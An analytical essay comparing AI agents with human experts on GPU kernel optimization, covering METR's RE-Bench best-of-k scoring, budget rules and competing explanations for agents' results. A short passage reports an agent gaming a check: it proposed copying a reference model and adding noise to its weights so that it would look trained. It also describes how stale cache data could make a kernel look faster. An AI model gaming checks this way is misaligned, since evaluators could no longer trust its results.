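METR then split each agent's eight-hour run into 16 separate half-hour attempts, using the same total GPU time. Each attempt began from a clean copy of the starting code, and METR kept the best result. Parikh says all the models did much better this way than in one long run. Barnes says the change helped the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than the older one, and that the two versions scored about the same without it.

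To get results for longer budgets, METR added more attempts, so 64 hours could mean 128 half-hour runs. Scores started between 0 and 0.2 at half an hour and reached about 0.6 for the best agent at 64 hours. They rose in a roughly straight line on a chart where each step along the time axis doubles the hours. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a 2026 post from METR researchers, joelbkr recalls that everyone at METR expected the curves to bend quickly, but the line stayed straight as they collected more data.

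A straight line on that kind of chart still means steeply diminishing returns. Going from 32 hours to 64 adds as much to the score as going from half an hour to one hour, but takes 64 times as much extra time. An agent can produce a nearly straight line without learning anything along the way, by making independent attempts and keeping the best. If the scores of those attempts follow a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four 1.03, the best of eight 1.42 and the best of 16 1.77. Each doubling adds a little less than the one before, but this would be hard to distinguish from a straight line in noisy data. For a kernel, the line has to flatten eventually because memory bandwidth sets a minimum runtime.

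The human results beyond eight hours also combine separate attempts. Nobody in the experiment worked for 16 hours. Parikh explains that METR calculated the 16-hour result by drawing two people's eight-hour attempts at random many times, taking the better score each time, and averaging those scores. It used four people's attempts for 32 hours and eight for 64.

It isn't clear whether the method underestimates or overestimates how well people would do with more time. It ignores the fact that a real person would start the ninth hour already knowing the problem. But its estimate also rises when METR draws a more talented person, and working a second day doesn't make anyone more talented. METR accepts that the method may not show how people would actually perform.

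The method also limits how far the human curve can rise. If about ten people tried each task, the best score among eight of them can't exceed the best score among all ten. The curve would flatten at long budgets even if people could still improve, because METR had no more people to draw from. Labenz noticed the curve starting to flatten and guessed, perhaps correctly, that people were approaching the limit of what was possible.

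### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a hypothetical agent finds a fast kernel in 10% of its half-hour attempts. If it keeps making separate attempts, it has a 34% chance of finding at least one in two hours (four attempts), 81% in eight hours and over 99% in 32. One continuous eight-hour run would need an 81% chance of success to match 16 half-hour attempts. An agent that does all its useful work in the first half hour and then makes no further progress will fall far short of that.

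Dividing the time the same way would work very badly for people. Someone who needs an hour to understand the problem has almost no chance in a half-hour attempt, and 16 such people would all run out of time before they understood it.

In practice, though, attempts by one model are not independent. They all draw on the same knowledge, so if a kernel needs a trick outside that knowledge, the model will probably fail every time. Suppose the agent never succeeds on half of all kernels and succeeds in 20% of attempts on the other half. Its average success rate per attempt is still 10%.

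| Time budget | Half-hour attempts | Chance of success, all kernels alike | Chance of success, half of kernels out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 hours | 4 | 34% | 30% |
| 8 hours | 16 | 81% | 49% |
| 32 hours | 64 | Over 99% | 50% |

The two cases look almost the same after two hours, but by 32 hours one agent succeeds nearly twice as often as the other. So a tester who puts the success rate of single attempts into the formula can badly overestimate what an agent will achieve with a long budget.

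The invented numbers can also help decide when to stop. If all kernels are alike, 16 failures are bad luck, and there is still an 81% chance that at least one of the next 16 attempts will succeed. If half are out of reach, 16 failures make it about 97% likely that this kernel is one of them, and the chance of success in the next 16 attempts is less than 3%. At that point it makes more sense to change something, such as the model, the prompt or the starting program, or to give a hint like the one Hume gave Claude Opus 4.5. METR's later KernelBench scaffold, with up to 300 attempts, partly avoids the problem by starting new attempts from earlier programs.

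### Is best-of-k fair?

Parikh thinks best-of-k is a fair way to use the time if a task meets two conditions. The agent must be able to see its score as it works, since otherwise it can't tell which attempt was best. The environment must also be easy to reset, so that a failed attempt does no lasting damage. He adds that an agent could sometimes replace a missing score with its own tests, but this seems hard to do in general.

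Kernel optimization meets both conditions about as well as any task in machine learning. The scorer returns a runtime during the attempt, and starting again only requires restoring some files. Luck also matters less than on the scaling-law task that METR dropped from its averages, because a lucky guess won't produce a kernel that is both fast and correct. In the scaling-law task, the contestant has to predict the best settings for a model too large to train during the task, so more attempts give more chances to guess well.

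In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Barnes says that most real tasks have no clear measure of success and can't be restarted in a sandbox, so taking the best of many attempts at them looks like cheating. If a company lets models run its whole research organisation, one unnoticed mistake affects everything else. The model's failure rate is then what matters, and a best-of-k score doesn't measure it. But she thinks AI research may need less reliability than some other things people worry about, such as an agent surviving on its own against human opposition. The humans at an AI company could build enough scaffolding around a model to benefit from it even if it quite often destroys things.

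joelbkr offers a good reply for tasks that do have a live score. A scaffold can run short attempts one after another, record the scores and submit the best program. From the outside, that is a single agent working for eight hours. Refusing to allow it on a kernel task would just mean testing the agent with a worse scaffold than its owner would use.

However, the reply doesn't work for tasks without a score, so the dispute is mostly about how far the kernel results generalise. An agent that wins by trying 16 times may be very useful for writing an isolated kernel but much less useful for deciding which kernels a company should rewrite.

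### Equal time or equal money

METR gave agents and human experts equal time because that was simpler than finding a fair budget for both labour and GPUs. Other rules would also be reasonable, and the choice of rule greatly affects how many attempts an agent gets.

In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Labenz put human labour at about fifteen times the agents' $123 in tokens, or roughly $1,850 for one person's eight hours. The table shows how much agent time would match one person's eight hours under different rules. The last two rows use Labenz's rough price of $2 an hour for an H100.

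| Held equal | Agent time per eight human hours |
| --- | --- |
| Clock time, summed over attempts | 8 hours |
| GPU hours | 8 hours |
| Labour cost | About 120 hours |
| Labour and GPU cost, task with one GPU | About 107 hours |
| Labour and GPU cost, task with six GPUs | About 71 hours |

The best agent averaged about 0.6 on RE-Bench with 64 hours, while people averaged 0.64 with eight hours, so people were clearly ahead at equal time in 2024. At equal labour cost, the agent would have had about 120 hours, and it would have roughly matched people if its score had kept rising at the same rate. Including GPU costs makes the comparison more favourable to people, especially on tasks that need several GPUs. Prices and models have changed since, so these ratios don't apply to current agents.

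Parikh objected to comparing agents at 64 hours with people at eight, because the agents get far more computing. Labenz concluded more generally that best-of-k helps less the more each attempt uses up a scarce resource. Parikh partly agreed, but pointed out that an agent can also divide a fixed amount of the resource into shorter attempts, as METR did within the eight hours. He also said agents often left their GPUs underused, so a person and an agent with equal GPU hours may not have done the same amount of computing.

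Equal token budgets are more useful for comparing agents with each other, because a time limit partly measures server speed. METR ran DeepSeek-V3 through an outside provider whose speed varied, and warns that the model's RE-Bench results are sensitive to this. On a faster server, the same model would get more done in an hour and could score higher. Equal token budgets wouldn't make sense for comparing agents with people, because people don't think in tokens.

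The summed hours also don't measure how soon the result arrives. An agent's independent attempts can run in parallel, so with 16 machines it can use its eight-hour budget in half an hour, when a person might still be reading the code. METR's equal-time rule therefore understates the agent's advantage for a company that has spare GPUs and needs a kernel urgently.

Which rule is best depends on the decision. For economic decisions and questions about automating AI research, joelbkr argues for comparing the total cost of people and agents, and thinks agents would look considerably better by that measure. The post lists several benchmarks that give agents much less time or money than people. In PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published machine-learning papers, people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. In WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning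 problems, agents spend at most a few dollars on tasks that would probably take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars.

Comparing agents and human experts at equal cost seems right for deciding whom to employ, but it is a worse measure of skill, because the winner may just be the side with the lower price. More time can also hide a large difference between models. METR found that DeepSeek-V3 with 16 hours did about as well on RE-Bench as OpenAI's o1 with one hour.

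### Does the 2024 pattern still hold?

In the same talk, Barnes predicted that on tasks with a clear score and easy restarts, a single run would eventually do as well as the best of k runs did then. An AI company can train a model on that model's best attempts, so that it regularly gets results it used to get only by luck.

Later results on RE-Bench fit her prediction. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* calculates each model's average success rate across the seven tasks from METR's published run logs.

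| Model | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Taking the best of k runs can hardly raise a 97% success rate. It could still raise the score, since a run that barely succeeds counts the same as one that far exceeds the target. The list doesn't define success, though in early 2025 METR counted a score of 0.8 or more as a success on most of its tasks. The list also doesn't show how scores changed with more time, so we can't tell from it whether newer agents level off later or just start higher.

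The table also shows that suite averages can be a poor guide to kernel skill. Although o1-preview succeeded in only about 1% of runs, it wrote the fastest kernel in the 2024 experiment.

METR's newer headline measure, the time horizon, doesn't show how the time budget changes who is ahead either. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, defines a task's length by how long it takes people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about 50 minutes therefore refers to how long the tasks take people. It does not mean that the model stops improving after 50 minutes, or that a person would overtake it then.

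For kernels, the best evidence comes from longer runs on other problems. On Anthropic's hiring test, Opus 4.5 reached 1,579 cycles after two hours and 1,487 after 11.5 hours, a 6% reduction. On the public version of the test, GLM 5.2 reached a cycle count 29% lower in a 48-hour run than in a three-hour run. NVIDIA's agent worked on an attention kernel for seven days and saved 40 successive versions. Agents can now make use of much more than a few hours on a kernel. However, the Opus 4.5 result doesn't show that one unbroken run would keep improving, because it comes from a harness that Anthropic has run with several attempts in parallel.

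Some newer agents also stop too early. In PostTrainBench, an agent gets ten hours on one H100 to improve a language model by further training. joelbkr reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several GPT-5 Codex models stopped after about two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score higher. Opus 4.5 also stopped early on the hiring test when it concluded that it had hit a memory limit. On a chart, stopping early looks like the old plateau, but it may be much easier to fix. An agent that has stopped can be told to continue, or that a better answer exists, while one going in circles probably needs a fresh start.

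METR's eight-hour human scores come from people who had 2024 chatbots, and a kernel engineer today would have a far better assistant. Comparing a 2026 agent with those scores therefore overstates the lead it would have over people working now. Anthropic's human results are more recent. The fastest human solution to its hiring test was still ahead of Claude in January 2026, but Hume didn't say how many hours it had taken. People could have overtaken agents after ten hours or after several weeks, and newer models may have since changed how long it takes.

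## Why agents do better on kernels than on other research tasks

In METR's 2024 experiment, an agent wrote the fastest kernel, but across all seven RE-Bench tasks, agents fell behind people when both had eight hours. Either the kernel task suited the agents or it didn't suit the people. There are five plausible explanations, which lead to different predictions. If agents did better because the task gives exact feedback, they should do well on any task with a clear score. If METR just had too few GPU specialists, the agents' advantage should shrink against better-qualified people.

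### The other six tasks

A revised version of METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), lists all seven tasks, each of which METR intended to take an expert about eight hours. The table includes the kernel task for comparison. Its trial times are rough estimates based on what a trial involves, not METR's measurements.

| Task | What the contestant does | One trial |
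| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimize a Kernel | Speeds up a prefix sum on a GPU | Seconds |
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speeds up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data) without changing the script's behavior | Minutes |
| Fix Embedding | Repairs a language model whose internal table of words is scrambled | Minutes to hours |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predicts the best settings for a large training run from much smaller ones | About a minute per small run |
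| Restricted Architecture | Builds a language model without division or exponentiation | Tens of minutes or more |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turns a small, old model into a chatbot whose answers a newer model prefers to those of two rivals | Tens of minutes |
| Scaffolding for Rust | Writes prompts and a scaffold that help GPT-3.5 solve contest problems in the programming language Rust | Minutes |

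In the scaling-law task, contestants choose the size and number of training steps for a model that takes 5 × 10^17 operations to train. They may only run experiments that use less than 10^16 operations, a fiftieth of that, so they get quick results from small models but can't test their final answer.

METR's list also shows that METR scores the kernel using the logarithm of the runtime, so the straight line that Labenz and Parikh discussed must refer to that logarithm.

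Parikh gave The Cognitive Revolution no scores for the other six tasks, and he and Labenz mentioned no other task on which an agent came first. Labenz noticed that the models differed a lot from task to task and asked whether there was a pattern. Parikh guessed that the scaffolds may have had an effect and said the differences might be partly chance.

### A newer comparison with the opposite result

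*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares kernels with other work by giving 17 models 36 tasks of four kinds. Each task starts from a correct but slow or weak program, which the agent has between two and twelve hours to improve. All models used the same scaffold and made three runs per task. The table shows average scores for some of the eleven main models.

| Model | CUDA kernels | Other system optimization | Model development | Puzzles |
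| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Grok-4-20 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Average of all eleven | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Kernels were the *worst* category for ten of the eleven models. The exception is Grok-4-20, which did even worse at model development.

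The scores aren't fully comparable across columns, because Xu and colleagues use two scales. For tasks about speed, the score is

½ × log(starting time ÷ agent's time) ÷ log(starting time ÷ reference time),

cut off at 0 and 1. An agent that matches the human-written reference solution scores 0.5. On tasks with a bounded measure of quality, which probably include most of model development, matching the reference scores 1. A kernel score of 0.38 may therefore be closer to a model-development score of 0.63 than it looks.

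Kernels compare more cleanly with the other system tasks (such as sorting, hashing and compression on ordinary processors), since those are also mostly about speed. All eleven models scored lower on the kernels than on those tasks. If the reference solution is ten times as fast as the starting code, a score of 0.38 means a speedup of about 5.8 times, and 0.67 means about 22 times.

But there are only four CUDA tasks, which cover cryptography, compression and the alignment of 3D scans, and none of them is a typical neural-network kernel. Some of the low scores have little to do with kernel skill. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored zero on all four tasks, and in 9 of its 12 runs it spent so long reasoning that it took fewer than ten actions before time ran out. One CUDA task produced half of all the zero scores that Xu and colleagues attribute to broken rules, such as the use of a forbidden function. No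 people did the tasks under a time limit, so the study can't show whether they would have done better than the agents.

Even so, an explanation of the 2024 kernel result should be able to say why it didn't carry over to these tasks.

### Exact feedback within seconds

A kernel is either correct or not, and a timer shows how fast it runs. If each trial takes 30 seconds, an agent can run 960 in eight hours, compared with 16 if each takes half an hour. Mistakes also waste less time. Parikh describes an agent that ran out of GPU memory, failed, and kept repeating the same mistake for some time. Another made an unfounded assumption and never went back to check it. An agent can recover from many errors like these when each takes only half a minute.

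This explanation predicts that agents do well wherever the score is clear and arrives quickly. Xu and colleagues' study provides good evidence for it, since persistence in measuring and revising predicted the final score better than the quality of the first attempt did. In one task, agents had to speed up an attention program written in C on an ordinary processor. Claude Opus 4.6 cut the program's runtime from about 750 milliseconds to 18 in 44 rounds of changes over roughly 40 minutes. The human-written reference takes 100 milliseconds. Grok-4-20 ran the test script once and stopped early, with little improvement.

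METR's time-horizon work provides similar evidence. METR rated its tasks for "messiness", which includes features of real work such as the lack of an automatic score, and models did worse on the messier tasks.

But feedback alone can't explain why kernels stood out in 2024. LLM Foundry is also scored on runtime, and its trials get shorter as the contestant improves the script. Xu and colleagues' CUDA tasks also come with a local test script, but agents did badly on them.

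The winning model, o1, also fits this explanation poorly. In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Barnes guesses that o1 was good at thinking within a bounded length but poor at running experiments and changing its plan in response, and that it mostly tried to do things in one step. Such a model should gain less than others from fast feedback. Its scaffold, AIDE, may have compensated by handling the search.

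Fast feedback is also easy to exploit. In the LLM Foundry task, an agent proposed copying the finished reference model instead of training one, and adding small random numbers to some of its weights so that it would look trained. METR's test only checked that the resulting weights were close to the reference. *Φ-Bench* (2026), which tests newer models such as Claude Opus 5 on kernels and larger infrastructure tasks, allows just one formal submission per kernel, because with more, an agent could use data left in the chip's cache by an earlier run to make the kernel appear faster. It allows up to 16 submissions on the larger optimization tasks and counts the best.

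A clear score could also matter during training. A company can generate thousands of kernel problems, have a model attempt them, and reinforce the attempts that produce the fastest kernels. Agents trained this way would have more practice at kernels than at tasks that are hard to grade. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this training they do. In the forum thread *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, one commenter guessed that OpenAI had trained o3 on tasks that were more like METR's general suite than like RE-Bench.

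### Short code that needs no context

A prefix-sum kernel fits in one file, and a contestant can write it without knowing the rest of a company's software. This could help agents, which lose track over long runs, and it removes the advantage people have at work from knowing their company's software.

METR measured that advantage by timing maintainers and outside contractors on several real issues from one of its own code repositories. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took the maintainer 20 minutes, while the contractor spent 113 and submitted work that still needed changes. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, but not with the maintainers'. If an expert's speed depends this much on knowing the code, a test on unfamiliar code will understate how fast experts work on code they know.

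That is a good reason to expect agents to do better on isolated kernels than on the same work inside a large codebase, and the GSO results from real software are consistent with this. But it does little to explain why agents do better on the kernel task than on the rest of RE-Bench. According to Parikh, most of the tasks sit in a single codebase, and all seven were new to the people who attempted them. The Rust task needs only a laptop and some prompts. If short, isolated code were enough, an agent should have had a fair chance of the top score on the Rust task too.

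### Techniques that models have already read about

Prefix sums are a textbook subject, so a model will have seen many versions in training. If that explains the agents' results, they should do well on familiar optimization problems and much worse on unfamiliar ones, even when the scoring is equally exact.

The closest thing to a test of the training-data explanation is Hume's pair of replacement hiring tests. Claude Opus 4.5 solved a data-transposition problem but failed on a puzzle with a tiny, unusual instruction set. Hume also attributes the difference to training data.

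Several things changed at once, so this isn't a clean test. The puzzles came without debugging tools, so a model might have failed because it lacked knowledge or because it couldn't see what its program was doing. They also rewarded short programs instead of fast ones. Opus 4.5 had needed extra time to think about the transposition, and Hume doesn't say whether he gave it extra time for the puzzle.

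An older episode suggests that a novel test question stays hard for AI models only for a while. In 2023 Hume based a live interview question on a niche problem from his own work. It relied more on problem solving than on knowledge, because early Claude models already knew a lot about the common tasks in Anthropic's other questions. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part, and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second.

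Xu and colleagues' results are mixed on this point. The attention program that Opus 4.6 made about 42 times faster is famous and has a well-documented solution. Agents did worse on the less familiar CUDA tasks, which involve cryptography and 3D scans. But they did best on the puzzles, such as scheduling instructions for a simple processor, which each depend on a single insight. Some of these puzzles, such as sorting networks, are classics, so a high score doesn't show that the models can handle truly novel problems.

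Familiarity alone can't explain why agents do better on kernels than on other RE-Bench tasks. Parikh calls fine-tuning GPT-2 a "very standard ML engineering task", and there are many guides to it online, yet he doesn't report an agent setting a record on it. METR's agents also failed to adapt FlashAttention 2 in early 2025, although its code and the papers about it were public, so a model can know a technique without being able to change it to fit a new constraint.

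### Many cheap attempts

Agents can write a dozen versions of a kernel in the time a person needs to write one, and finding the best version with the scorer takes almost no effort. If this is why agents do well, repeated attempts should help more on kernels than on other tasks.

Xu and colleagues report both the average and the best of three runs, which allows a rough check of whether kernels benefit more from repeated attempts. Over the eleven main models, taking the best of three adds 0.09 points on CUDA and on other system optimization, 0.15 on model development and 0.16 on puzzles. Kernels therefore gain no more points than the other tasks. They gain the most in proportion, about 58%, because their average is so low. Three runs are also far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that some kernel searches use.

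More attempts help only if some of them could succeed. *KernelBench* (2025) compared many separate attempts with repeated revision of one kernel and found that a bigger sampling budget has little effect when a model is very unlikely to solve the problem.

An agent also has to use the attempts available to it. In Xu and colleagues' study, Opus 4.6 took a median of 57 steps per run and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 12, which probably explains part of the gap between them. On a subset of 25 tasks without GPUs, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in a light scaffold and 0.64 in one with instructions to keep optimizing and not to submit the first version that worked. The second scaffold cost $2.05 per run, compared with $0.40 for the first.

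Agents seem to explore some RE-Bench tasks more than others. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reused recordings of earlier agent runs to test whether a record of failed attempts helps a new agent. It kept five of the seven tasks, including the kernel task, but left out the scaling-law task because the recorded agents had done little real exploration there, even though a small training run takes only about a minute. Evidently, agents don't always run experiments just because they are quick. On a kernel, the next thing to try is often obvious because the runtime immediately shows whether the last change helped.

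Limiting the number of experiments would remove some of the benefit of quick trials. *AlphaLab* (2026) ran one agent system in several optimization domains and capped each campaign at 50 experiments. On 54 kernel problems where both models wrote correct code, the average speedup over PyTorch's own compiler was 5.17x with GPT-5.2 and 4.63x with Claude Opus. Agents can therefore get large gains without thousands of attempts. However, these averages leave out the hard problems that one or both models failed to solve, and a few very large speedups can dominate them.

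### People without kernel experience

The remaining explanation is that METR had few kernel specialists to choose from. Matching people to tasks by background works only if the pool includes people with the relevant background, as it probably did for a task like fine-tuning.

If this is right, the agents' kernel only had to be better than what capable newcomers to Triton could write in a day. It need not have been unusually good, and METR's team did later improve on it. The agents' advantage should then fade when their code is compared with a specialist's, and Xu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their reference solutions come from experienced engineers and researchers who drew on problems from their own work. On average, Opus 4.6 scored below these references on kernels (0.38) and above them on other system tasks (0.67). But Xu and colleagues don't report how much effort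 went into each reference, so the low kernel score might just mean that the CUDA references were stronger.

Hume's original test provides some evidence that human inexperience alone doesn't explain the agents' results on kernels. The test required no special background, and only a few applicants had seen the technique behind it before, so a lack of kernel experience should have hurt them less than it did in Triton. Opus 4.5 still matched the best applicants, although with a hint. TTT-Discover also beat the specialists in the TriMul contest, though it needed a very large search.

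Of the five explanations, the shortage of specialists seems the most likely to account for how large the surprise was in 2024. Exact feedback and well-known techniques explain why o1-preview could write a good kernel at all, but several other tasks shared one or both of those features. The shortage was more particular to the kernel task. METR could check this explanation by giving the same task to a few professional kernel engineers.

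### Was there an advantage to explain?

A sceptic could say that an agent's top score on the kernel task was luck and needs none of the five explanations. METR tested several agents on seven tasks, and one agent came first on one task. Suppose agents were weaker than people on every task, with just a 15% chance of taking the top score on any given one. If the tasks are independent, the chance that an agent tops at least one of the seven is 1 − 0.85^7, or 68%. People would then have looked for reasons why agents are good at that task, whichever it was. The agents' repeated runs and the small number of human attempts make a lucky record even more likely.

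Stanford AIMS Lab lists a success rate of about 1% for o1-preview, which gives this view some support. A model that almost never succeeds can still hold a record if only its best run counts.

Agents' ability to write kernels is unlikely to be a fluke, because it has shown up in several tests. When METR tested o4-mini in 2025, the kernel was again the task that stood out. Opus 4.5 then matched the best applicants on a different kernel, and NVIDIA's agent improved on expert attention code.

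However, most of those results don't include a comparison with other research tasks, so they can't show that agents are better at kernels than at other work. Anthropic's internal suite does allow a comparison, but models reached the 40-hour level on its kernel task only about two months before they reached it on its forecasting task, and they reached it on the kernel task with the help of a special scaffold.

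### Kernels among other scored tasks in 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds in 97% of the RE-Bench runs in METR's newer logs, so the kernel task can hardly stand out by success rate any longer. In METR's time-horizon paper, a RE-Bench run succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. If the newer logs use the same threshold, Opus 4.6 almost always matches the average participant, whatever the task. Its lead may still be largest on the kernel task, but pass rates don't measure the size of a lead.

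Together with Xu and colleagues' results, this suggests that agents' performance now depends more on having a clear score than on whether the task is a kernel. Agents do well on many tasks where they can measure their progress, and writing GPU code for unfamiliar fields is among the harder of these tasks.

In January 2026 Hume wrote that Anthropic's performance engineers still had plenty to do, but that their work had shifted towards difficult debugging, designing systems, working out how to verify that they are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. He found these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context, which also makes it hard to run a timed contest in them.
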